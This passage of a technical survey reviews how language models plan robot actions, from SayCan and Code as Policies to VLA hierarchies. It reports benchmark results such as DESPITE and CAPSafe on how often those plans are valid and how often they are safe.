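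Only 8 percent of GPT-3's plans could run in the VirtualHome simulator, compared with 18 percent for Codex, a related model trained on program code. Some steps, such as "microwave the chocolate milk", used words that the simulator did not recognize. A plan also failed if it broke a precondition, for example by taking milk out of a closed fridge.

Huang and colleagues repaired the plans by using a second language model to compare each step with the 47,522 steps that VirtualHome allows, then substituting the one closest in meaning. They added the substitute to the text before asking for the next step, so that later steps would follow from one the simulated robot could do. They also chose an example task similar to the new one. The share of plans that the robot could execute rose to 73 percent for GPT-3 and 79 percent for Codex. The share that people judged correct fell to 66 percent for GPT-3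 and from 65 to 55 percent for Codex, partly because some steps had no good substitute.

GPT-3 had no operators in this experiment and received no information about the home it was planning for. VirtualHome's written preconditions and effects for its actions determined which plans counted as executable. A real kitchen has no such written rules.

### SayCan: usefulness times chance of success

Later that year, a team from Google and Everyday Robots connected a language model to a real robot with one arm. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, call the system SayCan. It works as follows:

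1. A person gives an instruction in ordinary words.
2. For each skill on a fixed list, the language model calculates how probable the skill's name is as the next step in a written answer to the instruction. It does not write freely, so it can only select skills that the robot has.
3. For each skill, a second neural network estimates from the camera image how likely the skill is to succeed if the robot starts it now.
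4. SayCan multiplies the two numbers and runs the skill with the largest product.
5. It adds the skill's name to the written answer and returns to step 2. It stops when "done" wins.

In symbols, the score of a skill is

p(skill's name | instruction, steps so far) × p(success | current state, skill)

The second factor is a value function like those used with options. During training, a skill received a reward of 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, so without discounting, the expected reward is the probability of success.

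Suppose the kitchen robot is at the table, holding the knife, and the drawer is closed. The instruction is again to put down the knife because a child is nearby. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Skill | Language score | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the knife in the drawer | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Put the knife on the table | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Open the drawer | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.21 |

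The language model gives the drawer the highest score, but the drawer is closed, so the second factor rules it out, as a precondition would. SayCan then puts the knife on the table.

The calculation does not take into account that opening the drawer would have made the best choice feasible. STRIPS would have found this step from the operators, because PlaceIn needs an open drawer and Open opens it. SayCan depends on the language model giving "open the drawer" a high score as a next step. A score of 0.30 would have been enough here, since 0.30 × 0.85 ≈ 0.26.

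The second factor measures whether a skill will work and does not account for harm. The robot can put the knife on the table just as well when a child is beside the table, so the child's presence does not lower the score.

SayCan's formula also assumes that a failed skill makes no progress. That is reasonable for a missed grasp, but a robot that drops a knife has made the situation worse.

SayCan also cannot report that no acceptable plan exists (guarantee 4). It always runs the skill with the largest product, however small that product is. If the drawer were locked, the skill involving the table would have by far the largest product. The closest SayCan comes to refusing is choosing "done", which also indicates that it has finished. By contrast, the method of Huang and colleagues ended the plan when the score fell below a minimum.

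The second factor may also describe a different policy from the one that moves the robot. In *Towards Helpful Robots*, Ichter and Hausman (2022) report that the team trained the robot's movements mainly by imitation, from 68,000 demonstrations that ten robots recorded over 11 months. The value functions came from reinforcement learning in a simulator. Ahn and colleagues found that the policies trained by imitation succeeded more often than those trained by reinforcement learning, so even if a value function was accurate for its own policy, its estimates could be wrong for the policy that moves the robot.

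### Which SayCan results belong to which model

Sources give two pairs of figures for SayCan, both based on 101 instructions, with three people judging each result. "Planned" means SayCan selected suitable skills, and "executed" means the robot did what the person had asked.

| Language model | Kitchen | Planned | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | Mock kitchen | 84% | 74% |
| PaLM | Real office kitchen | 81% | 60% |
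| FLAN | Probably the mock kitchen | 70% | 61% |

Google's PaLM model has 540 billion parameters, and its FLAN model has 137 billion. Ahn and colleagues added the PaLM results in the second version of their paper. A project page for the conference submission, *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), gives 70 and 61 percent without naming a model, but Ichter and Hausman attribute these figures to FLAN in a table. Ahn and colleagues print them beside PaLM's mock-kitchen results, so the FLAN figures most likely also come from the mock kitchen, where the robot's skills were trained.

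Without the second factor, PaLM planned correctly for 67 percent of the instructions instead of 84 percent. The drop was largest, from 64 to 18 percent, for 11 instructions that tested whether SayCan took account of the current situation, for example when part of the task was already done.

Ahn and colleagues attribute 65 percent of the errors to the language model and 35 percent to the success estimates. On long tasks, most failures occurred because SayCan chose "done" too early, for example after the robot had brought only one of two objects. Unlike STRIPS, SayCan has no written goal to prove before it stops.

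### Feedback in text

SayCan adds a skill's name to its list of steps whether or not the skill worked. If the robot drops a sponge, the list given to the language model still shows the sponge as picked up. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by adding reports to the language model's prompt after each step. One kind of report records whether the last skill succeeded, and another lists the objects in view. The language model can also generate a question for a person.

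In 120 trials in the same kind of kitchen, SayCan completed 31 percent of the tasks. Adding reports of success or failure raised this to 49 percent, and also adding the list of objects raised it to 60 percent. The difference was largest when the experimenters deliberately made skills fail. In those trials, SayCan completed none of the tasks that combined driving and handling objects, while the version with both additions completed 75 percent.

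This is a form of execution monitoring. PLANEX used the operators to calculate which facts to check, but the designers of Inner Monologue decide what to report, and nothing establishes that those reports are enough. For example, if the reports list only objects, the language model gets no report that a child has come to the table.

The reports can also be wrong, and after a false report of success, the robot continues as if the step had worked. Huang and colleagues found cases where the language model ignored the reports and proposed skills for objects that were not there. In the kitchen, a person supplied the list of objects, so those results do not show how well a camera system would have done.

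### Programs that call skills

*Code as Policies* (2022), also from Google, has the language model write a short Python program instead of selecting one skill at a time. The program calls functions that detect objects and functions that move the robot, and it can contain loops and conditions. For the knife, a program might look like this:

```
if child_near("table"):
    open_drawer()
    place_in("knife", "drawer")
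    close_drawer()
else:
    place_on("knife", "table")
```

The program states the condition about the child explicitly, and an engineer can read it before the robot moves. But the condition applies only to this program. A precondition in the PlaceOn operator applies to every plan that uses PlaceOn, whereas the language model has to include the test each time it writes a program, and it can do so only if somebody has supplied a function such as child_near.

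Later work restricts how such programs run. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) mentions a system that turns them into behavior trees, a structured type of robot controller, and revises them using feedback from execution.

### Adding a factor for safety

SayCan needs a list of all its skills, which becomes unwieldy when a robot can put any of a hundred objects in any of fifty places. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Grounded Decoding*, apply the multiplication to each word (or part of a word) of the step instead of to the finished step. The chosen word is the one with the largest value of

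p(word | instruction, words so far) × p_G(words so far including this one | current state)

where *p_G* is the product of one or more grounding functions. One function might estimate whether the robot can carry out the step, another whether the user would like it, and a third whether it is safe.

This adds a separate factor for harm, which SayCan lacked. In the knife example, suppose a safety function scores the table at 0.1 because a child is near. The product for the table falls from 0.24 to 0.02, and the robot opens the drawer. A safety score of 0.95 would leave the table slightly ahead. As with a penalty in reinforcement learning, other factors can outweigh a low safety score unless it is zero. Huang and colleagues suggest using functions based on written rules when a system must enforce hard constraints.

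The method was tested on packing food and utensils into boxes under safety constraints and user preferences. In simulation, the language model succeeded in 11 percent of trials alone and in 79 percent with the grounding functions. But the functions evaluate the words of a step, so they cover what happens during the movement only if someone has designed them to predict it.

### Reasoning models that direct VLA policies

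SayCan scored a fixed list of skills because its robot could perform only those skills. A VLA policy accepts short commands in ordinary language, so the upper layer can write whatever subtask seems useful. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Hi Robot (2025) as a system of this kind, which generates subgoals in language for a VLA policy to carry out.

The current Gemini Robotics system works in a similar way. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes how a developer declares a VLA policy or a navigation program as a tool that the reasoning model can call. Google DeepMind's model card describes ER 2 as a version of the general model Gemini 3.5 Flash that takes in video, sound and text and produces text. It processes video while the robot moves and determines when to continue to the next step, so the same network plans the task,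 monitors it and tests whether it is complete.

Hansen and Xu report that, in a test of tracking progress, ER 2 sorted video frames into five levels of completion, from 0–20 percent to 80–100 percent, and chose the right level 57.4 percent of the time. Guessing would give 20 percent. An error may be only one level off, so the 42.6 percent error rate is not the rate at which the robot misjudges the end of a task. On a separate test of finding the moment when a key event happens, ER 2 was 91.3 percent accurate.

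In tests, ER 2 also stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and restarted it once the area was clear. Unlike PLANEX, ER 2 can do this without an operator that mentions people, but its reaction has been shown only by testing and does not follow from a model that anyone can check.

A system of this kind no longer has SayCan's separate estimate for each skill. τ0-VLA, from a team at the Shanghai Innovation Institute, Agibot and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, adds a prediction of what each subtask would lead to. Cai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *τ0-VLA*, describe the procedure:

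1. A language model with vision updates a memory of what the robot has done and proposes the next subtask. If it is confident, the robot carries out the proposal.
2. Otherwise, the model proposes several subtasks. For each, an image generator called a world model produces a picture of the scene after the subtask.
3. A value model scores each subtask and its picture on a scale from clearly wrong to clearly correct.
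4. The system keeps the best candidates, proposes further subtasks from their predicted pictures, and repeats this to a set depth.
5. A last model reads the surviving sequences and writes the subtask that the robot will carry out.

With this search, the robots completed 23 of 30 trials across three tasks, compared with 16 of 30 without it. The tasks were making milk tea, ordering books by height and tidying a room. Each task had only ten trials per method, so the gains on individual tasks are uncertain.

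The predicted picture is the closest thing in these systems to an operator's effects. It can show consequences that nobody wrote down, such as a knife lying within a child's reach, but only those the head camera would see. The world model learned from pictures taken at the start and end of subtasks, so it predicts how a completed subtask looks, not whether the robot will complete it.

The value model learned to score subtasks by comparison with the correct next step in recorded demonstrations. It would therefore give a picture of the knife beside the child a low score only if it had learned in training that such a step was wrong. The last model may also write a subtask that was not among the candidates, so the robot can carry out a step whose result the system never predicted.

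The upper layer needs its memory to track facts that a camera cannot show. When the robots cooked tomatoes and eggs, adding salt barely changed the camera image, so VLA policies working without the upper layer tended to add it again or leave it out. None of them completed the dish in any of ten trials, while τ0-VLA with the upper layer and its memory completed it in four.

### A numerical signal in place of words

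The two layers can communicate in numbers instead of words. In Helix, which Figure AI introduced in 2025, a slow vision-language model passes a list of numbers to a policy that controls the robot 200 times per second. Zhang and colleagues call this list a continuous semantic latent. It can carry details that are awkward to put into words, such as the exact angle of a grasp.

Nobody can read a command sent as a list of numbers without another tool to interpret it. If the upper layer instead outputs text such as "put the knife on the table", a person or a filter can stop the command before the robot moves, and an investigator can find it in a log afterwards.

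*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (November 2026) describes A²-MEAS, in which a VLA policy normally works alone. When something goes wrong, a coordinating vision-language model called MetaBrain pauses the policy, calls on other programs to examine the scene, and writes a correction in words. A learned encoder combines this correction with positions in the image, recent movements and the policy's own proposal to produce a numerical code that changes how the policy moves the robot.

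MetaBrain treats "no" and "unknown" differently. If the programs find that a grasp is not secure, it prepares a correction, and if they cannot determine whether the grasp is secure, it requests another look. Basic PDDL, by contrast, treats any unrecorded fact as false.

The corrections and supporting checks in A²-MEAS raised the share of fully completed tasks from 40.6 to 45.4 percent on the 100 simulated household tasks of the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a robotics competition. A simpler version of the correction method, without MetaBrain, had a larger effect on a real robot making coffee. After mishandling the filter, the robot recovered in 94 of 100 trials at one step and 82 of 100 at another, compared with 14 and 8 when the policy simply tried again.

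### General models as robot agents

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can control a robot without a VLA policy. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin et al., 2026) used it for 14 of the 100 tasks in the BEHAVIOR Challenge. Astra had three tools. One returned camera images, one gave the position of each pixel in space, and one moved the robot to a target, such as a given gripper position. A conventional controller carried out each movement and reported whether the robot had arrived, stalled or run out of time.

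Before the evaluation, Astra practiced each task on other layouts of the scene. During practice it could save the scene, try a difficult part, read which of the written goal conditions were true, and restore the scene if it failed. It wrote down the commands that worked. Larchenko and colleagues then froze the whole conversation and started each evaluation from a copy of it. During evaluation, Astra had neither the goal conditions nor the ability to restore the scene.

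The challenge scores an attempt by the share of goal conditions that are true at the end. Astra averaged 0.639 on the 14 tasks, compared with 0.108 for the team's VLA policy. The team had picked these tasks because the policy was weak on them, so the gap would be smaller over all 100. A typical attempt took about 17 times longer than real time and cost tens of dollars. The simulation paused while Astra worked, but in a real kitchen the child would keep moving during that time.

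The team finished ninth. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) reports that second place went to a world action model, a policy that predicts future images as well as movements. General models can also direct trained policies instead of replacing them. On five BEHAVIOR tasks, the agent system in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) completed 37 of 100 attempts, while π0.5, a widely used VLA policy, completed 7 by itself.

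Larchenko and colleagues also tried having a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, monitor the cameras while the VLA policy ran. It could call Astra for a short recovery. They found no gain they could attribute to these recoveries. On one task, two monitored runs scored 0.67, compared with 0.17 for the policy alone, but Astra never intervened in one of those two runs.

In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang and colleagues tested Astra on 42 other simulated tasks, without practice. It completed 22.5 percent of 2,100 attempts. The best of the 40 trained policies on the benchmark's public leaderboard completed 19.3 percent, and GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, completed 0.9 percent with the same tools as Astra. Astra did best on tasks that depend on understanding an instruction, but completed only 4 percent of those that require precision.

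Ordinary software converted Astra's targets into joint movements and rejected invalid ones, but it did not guarantee that the arm would avoid collisions. In one attempt, Astra knocked over a tower of blocks while reaching for the next block. A task and motion planner would have checked the arm's path for collisions with the tower. In tests on real robots, unsafe movements damaged equipment.

For robots sold to households, a person still does part of the monitoring. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) notes that the company 1X sells its humanoid NEO with remote supervision by an expert for chores the robot cannot yet do alone.

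### What language models added

The most visible gain is that people can give instructions in their own words. A user told SayCan they had just worked out and wanted a drink and a snack, and the robot brought water and an apple. In PDDL, someone would have had to write a goal that defined a suitable snack. SayCan also planned about as well for instructions in Chinese, French and Spanish as for English ones.

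SayCan also didn't require anyone to write a planning domain. To add drawers, Ahn and colleagues supplied the new skills with their names and value functions, and added an example to the language model's prompt. SayCan then chose the right steps for all 21 requests involving drawers, but the robot carried out only a third of them because its drawer skills often failed. A classical planner would have needed new operators, and perhaps changes to old ones, since a robot can't reach an object in a closed drawer.

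Language models also bring general knowledge about objects and people. In one Inner Monologue trial, a block was too heavy to lift, and after a person mentioned this, the language model proposed finding a lighter one. The model had no operators, so nobody had to write one that mentioned weight. Similarly, a language model given the text "a child is nearby" can connect the knife with danger, although nobody has defined a predicate such as within-reach. Researchers need to measure how reliably language models act on such knowledge.

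### What took the operator's place

The table compares each design with STRIPS and PLANEX. Most of the newer designs have something that partly serves as a precondition, but few predict effects. A plan validator needs predicted effects to calculate the state after each step, and cannot do so from a skill's name and probability of success. Most of the designs also lack a written goal, so the model that chose the steps usually also decides when the task is finished.

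| Design | Precondition | Effect | Goal test | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIPS and PLANEX | Written formula | Add and delete lists | Proof that the goal is true | Kernels calculated from the operators |
| GPT-3 in VirtualHome | Closest step on a list of allowed steps | None | The plan ends | None |
| SayCan | Learned chance of success | None | "Done" gets the highest score | New success estimates before each step |
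| Inner Monologue | Learned chance of success (in the kitchen) | None | The language model ends the plan | Reports in text |
| Code as Policies | Conditions written into the program | None | The program ends | Checks written into the program |
| Grounded Decoding | Grounding functions applied to each word | None | The language model ends the plan | New grounding scores before each step |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | The model's judgment | The model's judgment | Progress judged from video | The same video |
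| τ0-VLA | Score of the predicted picture | Predicted picture | Memory of completed steps | New images and a corrected memory |
| Helix | Not readable in the signal | Not readable in the signal | Not readable in the signal | Not readable in the signal |
| A²-MEAS | Checks by diagnostic programs | Predicted image features | MetaBrain's check of the result | MetaBrain and the diagnostic programs |
| GPT-6 Astra in BEHAVIOR | Notes from practice | Notes from practice | Written conditions in practice, the model's judgment afterwards | Images and a report after each movement |

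## How often language-model plans work and how often they are safe

The table plan for the knife works but is dangerous. A language model could become very good at writing plans that work (guarantees 1 and 2) and still leave knives within reach of children (guarantee 3). Researchers have measured how often plans work separately from how often they are safe.

### Frontier models against classical planners

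Early results on validity were poor. Zhang and colleagues, in the paper that introduced the knife example, report that Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 planning by itself succeeded only about 12 percent of the time. The test problems of that period were also small. Block-stacking problems in PlanBench, a widely used benchmark, had at most five blocks and needed at most 16 steps.

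Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave newer models much harder problems. They posted the study in November 2025 and have since added later models. They used eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including stacking blocks, running an elevator, and making sandwiches for children with allergies. For each domain, they generated 45 new problems to reduce the risk that a model had seen them in training. The largest block-stacking problem had 477 blocks.

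Each model received the PDDL domain and problem, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and the plan validator VAL checked its answer. Three classical planners, LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each problem. LAMA is the usual baseline in such studies, and the other two each won a track of the 2023 competition.

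| Planner | Problems solved (of 360) | Solved with renamed symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

For the last column, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name in the problem with a random string, so that a fact like on(knife, table) might read xq(b7, m2). The renaming doesn't affect a classical planner, which uses only the structure of the operators. With the random names, GPT-5 solved a quarter fewer problems, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer.

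Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognized familiar domains, such as the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, despite the random names. All of these cases were in four of the eight domains. Recognition might have helped it recall solution methods from training, but this was probably not decisive, because its total score fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the four domains it recognized and from 141 to 134 in the other four.

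Several of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found an elevator plan of 1,729 steps. A planner that got each step right 99.9 percent of the time, with independent errors, would complete a plan of that length only 18 percent of the time.

Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed on 115 problems, and its results varied greatly between domains. It solved all 45 problems about collecting spanners to tighten nuts, where the same few actions repeat, while the best classical planner solved 38. It solved 16 problems about coordinating planetary rovers, while LAMA solved 34. The language models also need far more computing resources. The classical planners typically needed seconds on one processor core, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory.

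None of these models is sound or complete. A validator can make up for the unsoundness by rejecting invalid plans, but it cannot supply guarantee 4. The study counted only the valid plans each planner found, so it did not test whether the models could recognize an unsolvable problem.

The models in this study had the operators, unlike SayCan and most other language-model skill planners. Corrêa and colleagues' results therefore show only that a language model can replace the search algorithm in a classical planner when an engineer has already described the robot's skills.

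### Hidden dangers in DESPITE

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, DESPITE (April 2026), also gives language models the operators but doesn't state the dangers. Each of its 12,279 tasks has two versions, and the language model sees only the basic one. That version contains the operators, the initial state, the goal and facts that hint at a danger, such as child-near(table).

The second version adds a counter, *d*, which starts at zero. Dangerous actions have a conditional effect that raises it. For PlaceOn, it could look like this:

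```
(when (child-near ?f) (increase (danger) 1))
```

In general, suppose that action *aᵢ* has the danger condition *c* and adds *δ* to the counter. Then

- *dᵢ* = *dᵢ₋₁* + *δ* if *c* is true in *sᵢ₋₁*
- *dᵢ* = *dᵢ₋₁* otherwise

A plan is safe if it solves the basic problem and *dₙ* = 0. The benchmark's validator calculates *dₙ* by replaying the plan, so the same plan always gets the same verdict. Many other safety benchmarks use a language model as the judge, and its verdict can change between runs.

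Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong if the danger conditions behind them are wrong. Zhang and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, turn household tasks, US emergency-department injury records and a database of social norms into planning problems that include dangers. People then reviewed the problems and rejected about a third. They rejected more than half of those based on social norms, because it was often unclear whether a rule for people should also apply to robots.

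The benchmark has three main measures:

- **Feasibility (F)** is the share of tasks for which the model's plan is executable and reaches the goal.
- **Safety (S)** is the share for which the plan is feasible and triggers no danger.
- **Safety intention (SI)** is the share for which the plan would trigger no danger if every step could run. To find out, the validator changes the state before each action so that the action's preconditions hold.

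Safety intention distinguishes a model whose plan does nothing to protect the child from one whose plan includes steps to protect her but contains a mistake. The third plan below omits the step of opening the drawer.

| Plan | Feasible | Safe | Safe intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoveTo(table), PlaceOn(knife, table) | yes | no | no |
| MoveTo(table), Open(drawer), PlaceIn(knife, drawer), Close(drawer) | yes | yes | yes |
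| MoveTo(table), PlaceIn(knife, drawer), Close(drawer) | no | no | yes |

### Planning improved faster than safety

Zhang and colleagues tested 23 models, using versions available in November 2025. Their main results come from 1,044 tasks that a panel of seven models had often failed, so the failure rates are higher than they would be over the whole benchmark. The other tasks were not trivial either, since Mistral Large, which was not on the panel, planned safely in 64 percent of a sample of 100.

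The last column of the table multiplies feasibility by safety intention.

| Model | F | SI | S | F × SI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 99.5% | 81.4% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.6% | 71.6% | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, with reasoning | 99.3% | 56.9% | 56.3% | 56.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 50.3% | 44.8% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.2% | 47.2% | 16.8% | 25.1% |
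| Llama 3.1 405B | 52.5% | 52.0% | 21.6% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, without reasoning | 51.4% | 46.4% | 19.0% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5% | 41.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro produced valid plans most often, failing on only 0.4 percent of the tasks. For another 28.3 percent, its plan was valid but dangerous. (The paper's main text gives 28.7 percent, which includes the invalid plans.) GPT-5 was the safest, but nearly one in five of its valid plans was still dangerous.

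Among the 18 open-source models, which have between 3 billion and 671 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in size went with these average gains:

- feasibility: 26.8 percentage points
- safety: 12.0 points
- safety intention: 4.5 points

Larger models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked. Reasoning before answering also improved DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's feasibility, which nearly doubled, more than its safety intention, which rose by about 10 points. If the trend for open-source models continued, such a model would need about 200,000 trillion parameters to match GPT-5's safety intention, so size is unlikely to explain GPT-5's higher score. Zhang and colleagues suspect its training is responsible, but the published descriptions are too vague to identify the cause.

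They also propose a product rule, S ≈ F × SI, which accounts for 99 percent of the variation in safety across the 23 models. Part of this agreement follows from the definitions. If a plan is feasible, the validator has no preconditions to repair, so the plan is safe exactly when its safety intention is good. S is therefore F multiplied by the share of *feasible* plans with a good safety intention. The rule holds if that share is close to SI, the share among all plans, as it must be when nearly all of a model's plans are feasible.

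The models in the middle of the range are a better test of the rule, and it overestimates their safety. It predicts 25 percent for Qwen3-Coder, which achieved 17 percent, possibly because a safe plan usually takes an extra action, which adds another chance to make a mistake. A weak planner's safe plans would then fail more often than its dangerous ones.

Safety intention is also hard to interpret for the weakest models. The formula counts an empty plan as well-intentioned because it triggers no danger, and the validator skips any action the domain does not define. Llama 3.2 3B could hardly plan but scored 41 percent. People who inspected 50 of the benchmark's plans agreed with the automatic label every time, so the measure is not arbitrary. But if garbled plans raise the scores of small models, safety intention may improve somewhat faster than 4.5 points per tenfold increase in model size.

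### When models overlook a danger

Long tasks mainly made valid plans harder to find. Models overlooked dangers more often when the safe plan needed many more actions than the dangerous one. The drawer plan has two more actions than the table plan, while the typical difference in the benchmark is one.

Social dangers were harder to avoid than physical ones. GPT-5 produced safe plans for 87 percent of the tasks with a physical danger and 64 percent of those involving privacy, trust or social norms. In one such task, a delivery robot had to wait for a church service to finish, but a model's plan had the robot interrupt the service.

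Giving models irrelevant actions to choose from also made their plans less safe. Zhang and colleagues added between 2 and 64 such actions to each of 50 tasks, without changing the dangers. Across seven models, safety fell by an average of 18.6 points. GPT-5-mini still found a valid plan almost every time, but its safety fell by 22.9 points. A household robot has many skills irrelevant to any one task, so its plans may be less safe than the benchmark suggests.

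### Later tests

A model may identify a danger when asked about it and still produce a plan that ignores it. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in two ways. The first test gave each model a single action and a description of the room, and asked whether the action was safe. Gemini 3 Pro identified 99.2 percent of the unsafe actions, but it also labeled 22.7 percent of the safe ones unsafe.

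The next test required whole plans in simulated homes with an average of 12 possible hazards. For example, when the task was to microwave a slice of potato, the microwave might contain a metal spoon, and one of the potatoes might have gone bad. Gemini completed 93.4 percent of the tasks but only 35.8 percent safely. The number of hazards does not explain this gap. If Gemini had caught each of 12 hazards 99.2 percent of the time, about 91 percent of its plans would have been safe.

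However, the question about single actions included a safety reminder, while the basic planning prompt did not mention safety. When Farag and colleagues added safety guidelines summarizing the benchmark's hazards, Gemini no longer had to identify them all itself, and the share of tasks it completed safely rose to 67.5 percent. Adding examples of safe plans and a chance for Gemini to revise its own plan raised the share to 78.2 percent.

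Some of these hazards are also milder than a knife near a child. One is leaving a cabinet open, which Weld and Etzioni would have handled with a restore rule. After Gemini revised its plans, 62 percent of the remaining unsafe tasks were unsafe only because of what the plans left behind at the end.

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models on the decisions they make from images instead of on plans. The model sees one image or a short sequence from a generated video and must decide whether the robot should go ahead, go ahead with precautions, refuse or ask a question. In the sequences, it can also choose to recover from a failure or call a person. An answer is fully correct only if the response is right, the model identifies the risk and the next action is workable. GPT-5 judges the last two points, and it agreed with human experts more than 90 percent of the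 time.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct, single images | 56.1% | 55.8% |
| Fully correct, sequences | 61.5% | 57.2% |
| Went ahead when it should have intervened, single images | 4.6% | 6.5% |
| Held back when it was safe to go ahead, single images | 49.2% | 41.7% |

These scores are not comparable with DESPITE's, because a model can fail here by being too careful. Most errors on safe tasks would make a kitchen robot annoying, for example because it would ask for help with a harmless plate. The test also requires the model to name a risk in every answer, which may make it more cautious than a robot that is only told to put something down.

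In sequences that called for precautions, Astra sometimes identified the danger correctly and chose the right kind of response, but its proposed action or precautions were still inadequate in 27.1 percent of those cases.

### A classical planner would miss the same dangers

DESPITE does not show that a classical planner would have been safer on the same problems. In the basic version of the knife problem, child-near(table) does not appear in any precondition, effect or goal, so STRIPS or Fast Downward would ignore it. A planner that looks for the shortest plan would choose the table, which takes two actions instead of four. Since the safe plan is usually longer in DESPITE, such a planner would tend to choose the dangerous plan throughout the benchmark.

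A validator would also accept that plan. *SafeInferCom* (2026) uses a validator to monitor a language model while it writes a plan, but its checks do not cover omissions in the symbolic model either.

A classical planner can solve every task in the benchmark safely if someone has written down the danger conditions, because Zhang and colleagues kept only the tasks for which planning engines found both a safe plan and a dangerous one.

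So the language models supplied knowledge about danger that the operators lacked. Nobody told GPT-5 that a knife near a child is dangerous, and it still planned safely in 81 percent of a difficult set of tasks. It inferred the danger from the names of the predicates and objects. If someone replaced those names with random strings, as Corrêa and colleagues did, Gemini 3.1 Pro could probably still find a valid plan for the knife, but it could not infer that xq(m2) means a child is at the table.

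This knowledge is less reliable than a written rule. A sound planner avoids a danger written into PlaceOn however many other skills the robot has, but a language model that chose the drawer yesterday may choose the table after someone installs 20 more skills. Only testing can show which dangers a language model fails to avoid.

### From the plan to the robot's movements

The figures so far assume that the robot follows the plan. In current systems, that depends on the VLA policy that receives each step as a command. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, June 2026) studies such systems using the terms of the options framework. The upper model chooses an option by writing a command, the VLA policy carries it out, and a termination condition returns control to the upper model. The paper's control loop has no equivalent of an initiation set, so the upper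 model may issue any command at any time.

A two-armed robot attempted each of 15 simulated tabletop tasks 200 times. In the table, "best" combines the most successful version of every component, and "simple" is a basic two-layer system. In the last column, the VLA policy received the whole task as a single command.

| Tasks | Best | Simple | VLA policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, such as putting a banana in a bowl | 78% | 70% | 70% |
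| Several steps | 67% | 41% | 25% |
| Indirect instructions, such as "the sourest fruit" | 81% | 66% | 51% |

Even the best system failed at more than one in five of the one-step tasks. An operator for putting a banana in a bowl would predict that the banana ends up in the bowl, and that prediction would often be false. This system also received data from the simulator on which objects were touching, which a real robot would have to infer. On a real robot without that data, the best system put 12 of 15 pieces of fruit on the right plates, compared with 9 for the simple system and 3 for the VLA policy alone.

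A larger upper model made little difference. With reasoning turned on, the smallest of three Gemini models did as well as the largest. The lower layer mattered much more, particularly its ability to follow commands worded in different ways. When Hu and colleagues trained a small VLA policy further on demonstrations from the same simulator, its success on multi-step tasks fell from 41 to 8 percent.

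The upper model also needs a signal when a command is complete. Hu and colleagues used a second model to detect when a step was done, then deliberately added errors to its output. An error rate of 10 percent did not reduce the success rate, but at higher rates, false reports of completion reduced it sharply because the upper model moved on too early. PLANEX was also vulnerable to false reports of this kind.

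A VLA policy can also competently carry out the wrong command. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (October 2026), Jiang, Cao and colleagues tested two VLA policies and two world action models in scenes where the robot had learned to pick up a certain object. They asked it for a different object that was visible and within reach. In simulation, the four policies went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 percent of trials and for the requested one in at most 13 percent. On real robots, the VLA policy GR00T N1.7 went for the original object in 94.2 percent of trials.

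Ordinary success rates did not reveal this problem, because all four policies completed at least 98 percent of these simulated tasks with the original instructions. One of them, FastWAM, still completed 87 percent when the instruction was replaced with an unrelated sentence.

The two VLA policies still encoded the new instruction. Jiang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the policies' internal representations of the instruction, and these classifiers identified the requested object almost perfectly. This shows that the policies retained which object the words named, but not that they had connected those words with the object on the table. In one example, the policy's attention stayed on the tomato sauce after the instruction changed to barbecue sauce.

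A plausible cause of poor command following is training data that pairs each scene with a single task, because the policy can then infer what to do from the scene alone. Consistent with this explanation, the whole system's success rate fell from 73 to 32 percent when Hu and colleagues trained another VLA policy on only one instruction. However, Jiang and colleagues did not establish a causal mechanism, and policies with more varied training may follow commands better.

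A readable command therefore protects the child from the knife less than it appears to. The upper model may correctly write "put the knife in the drawer", and a validator or a person may approve it, but if the robot has always put knives on the table in that kitchen, the VLA policy might do so again. Jiang and colleagues' experiment does not show how often this would happen, because they changed which object the robot should pick up, not where it should put it. A success detector could notice that the drawer is empty, but only after the robot had left the knife next to the child.

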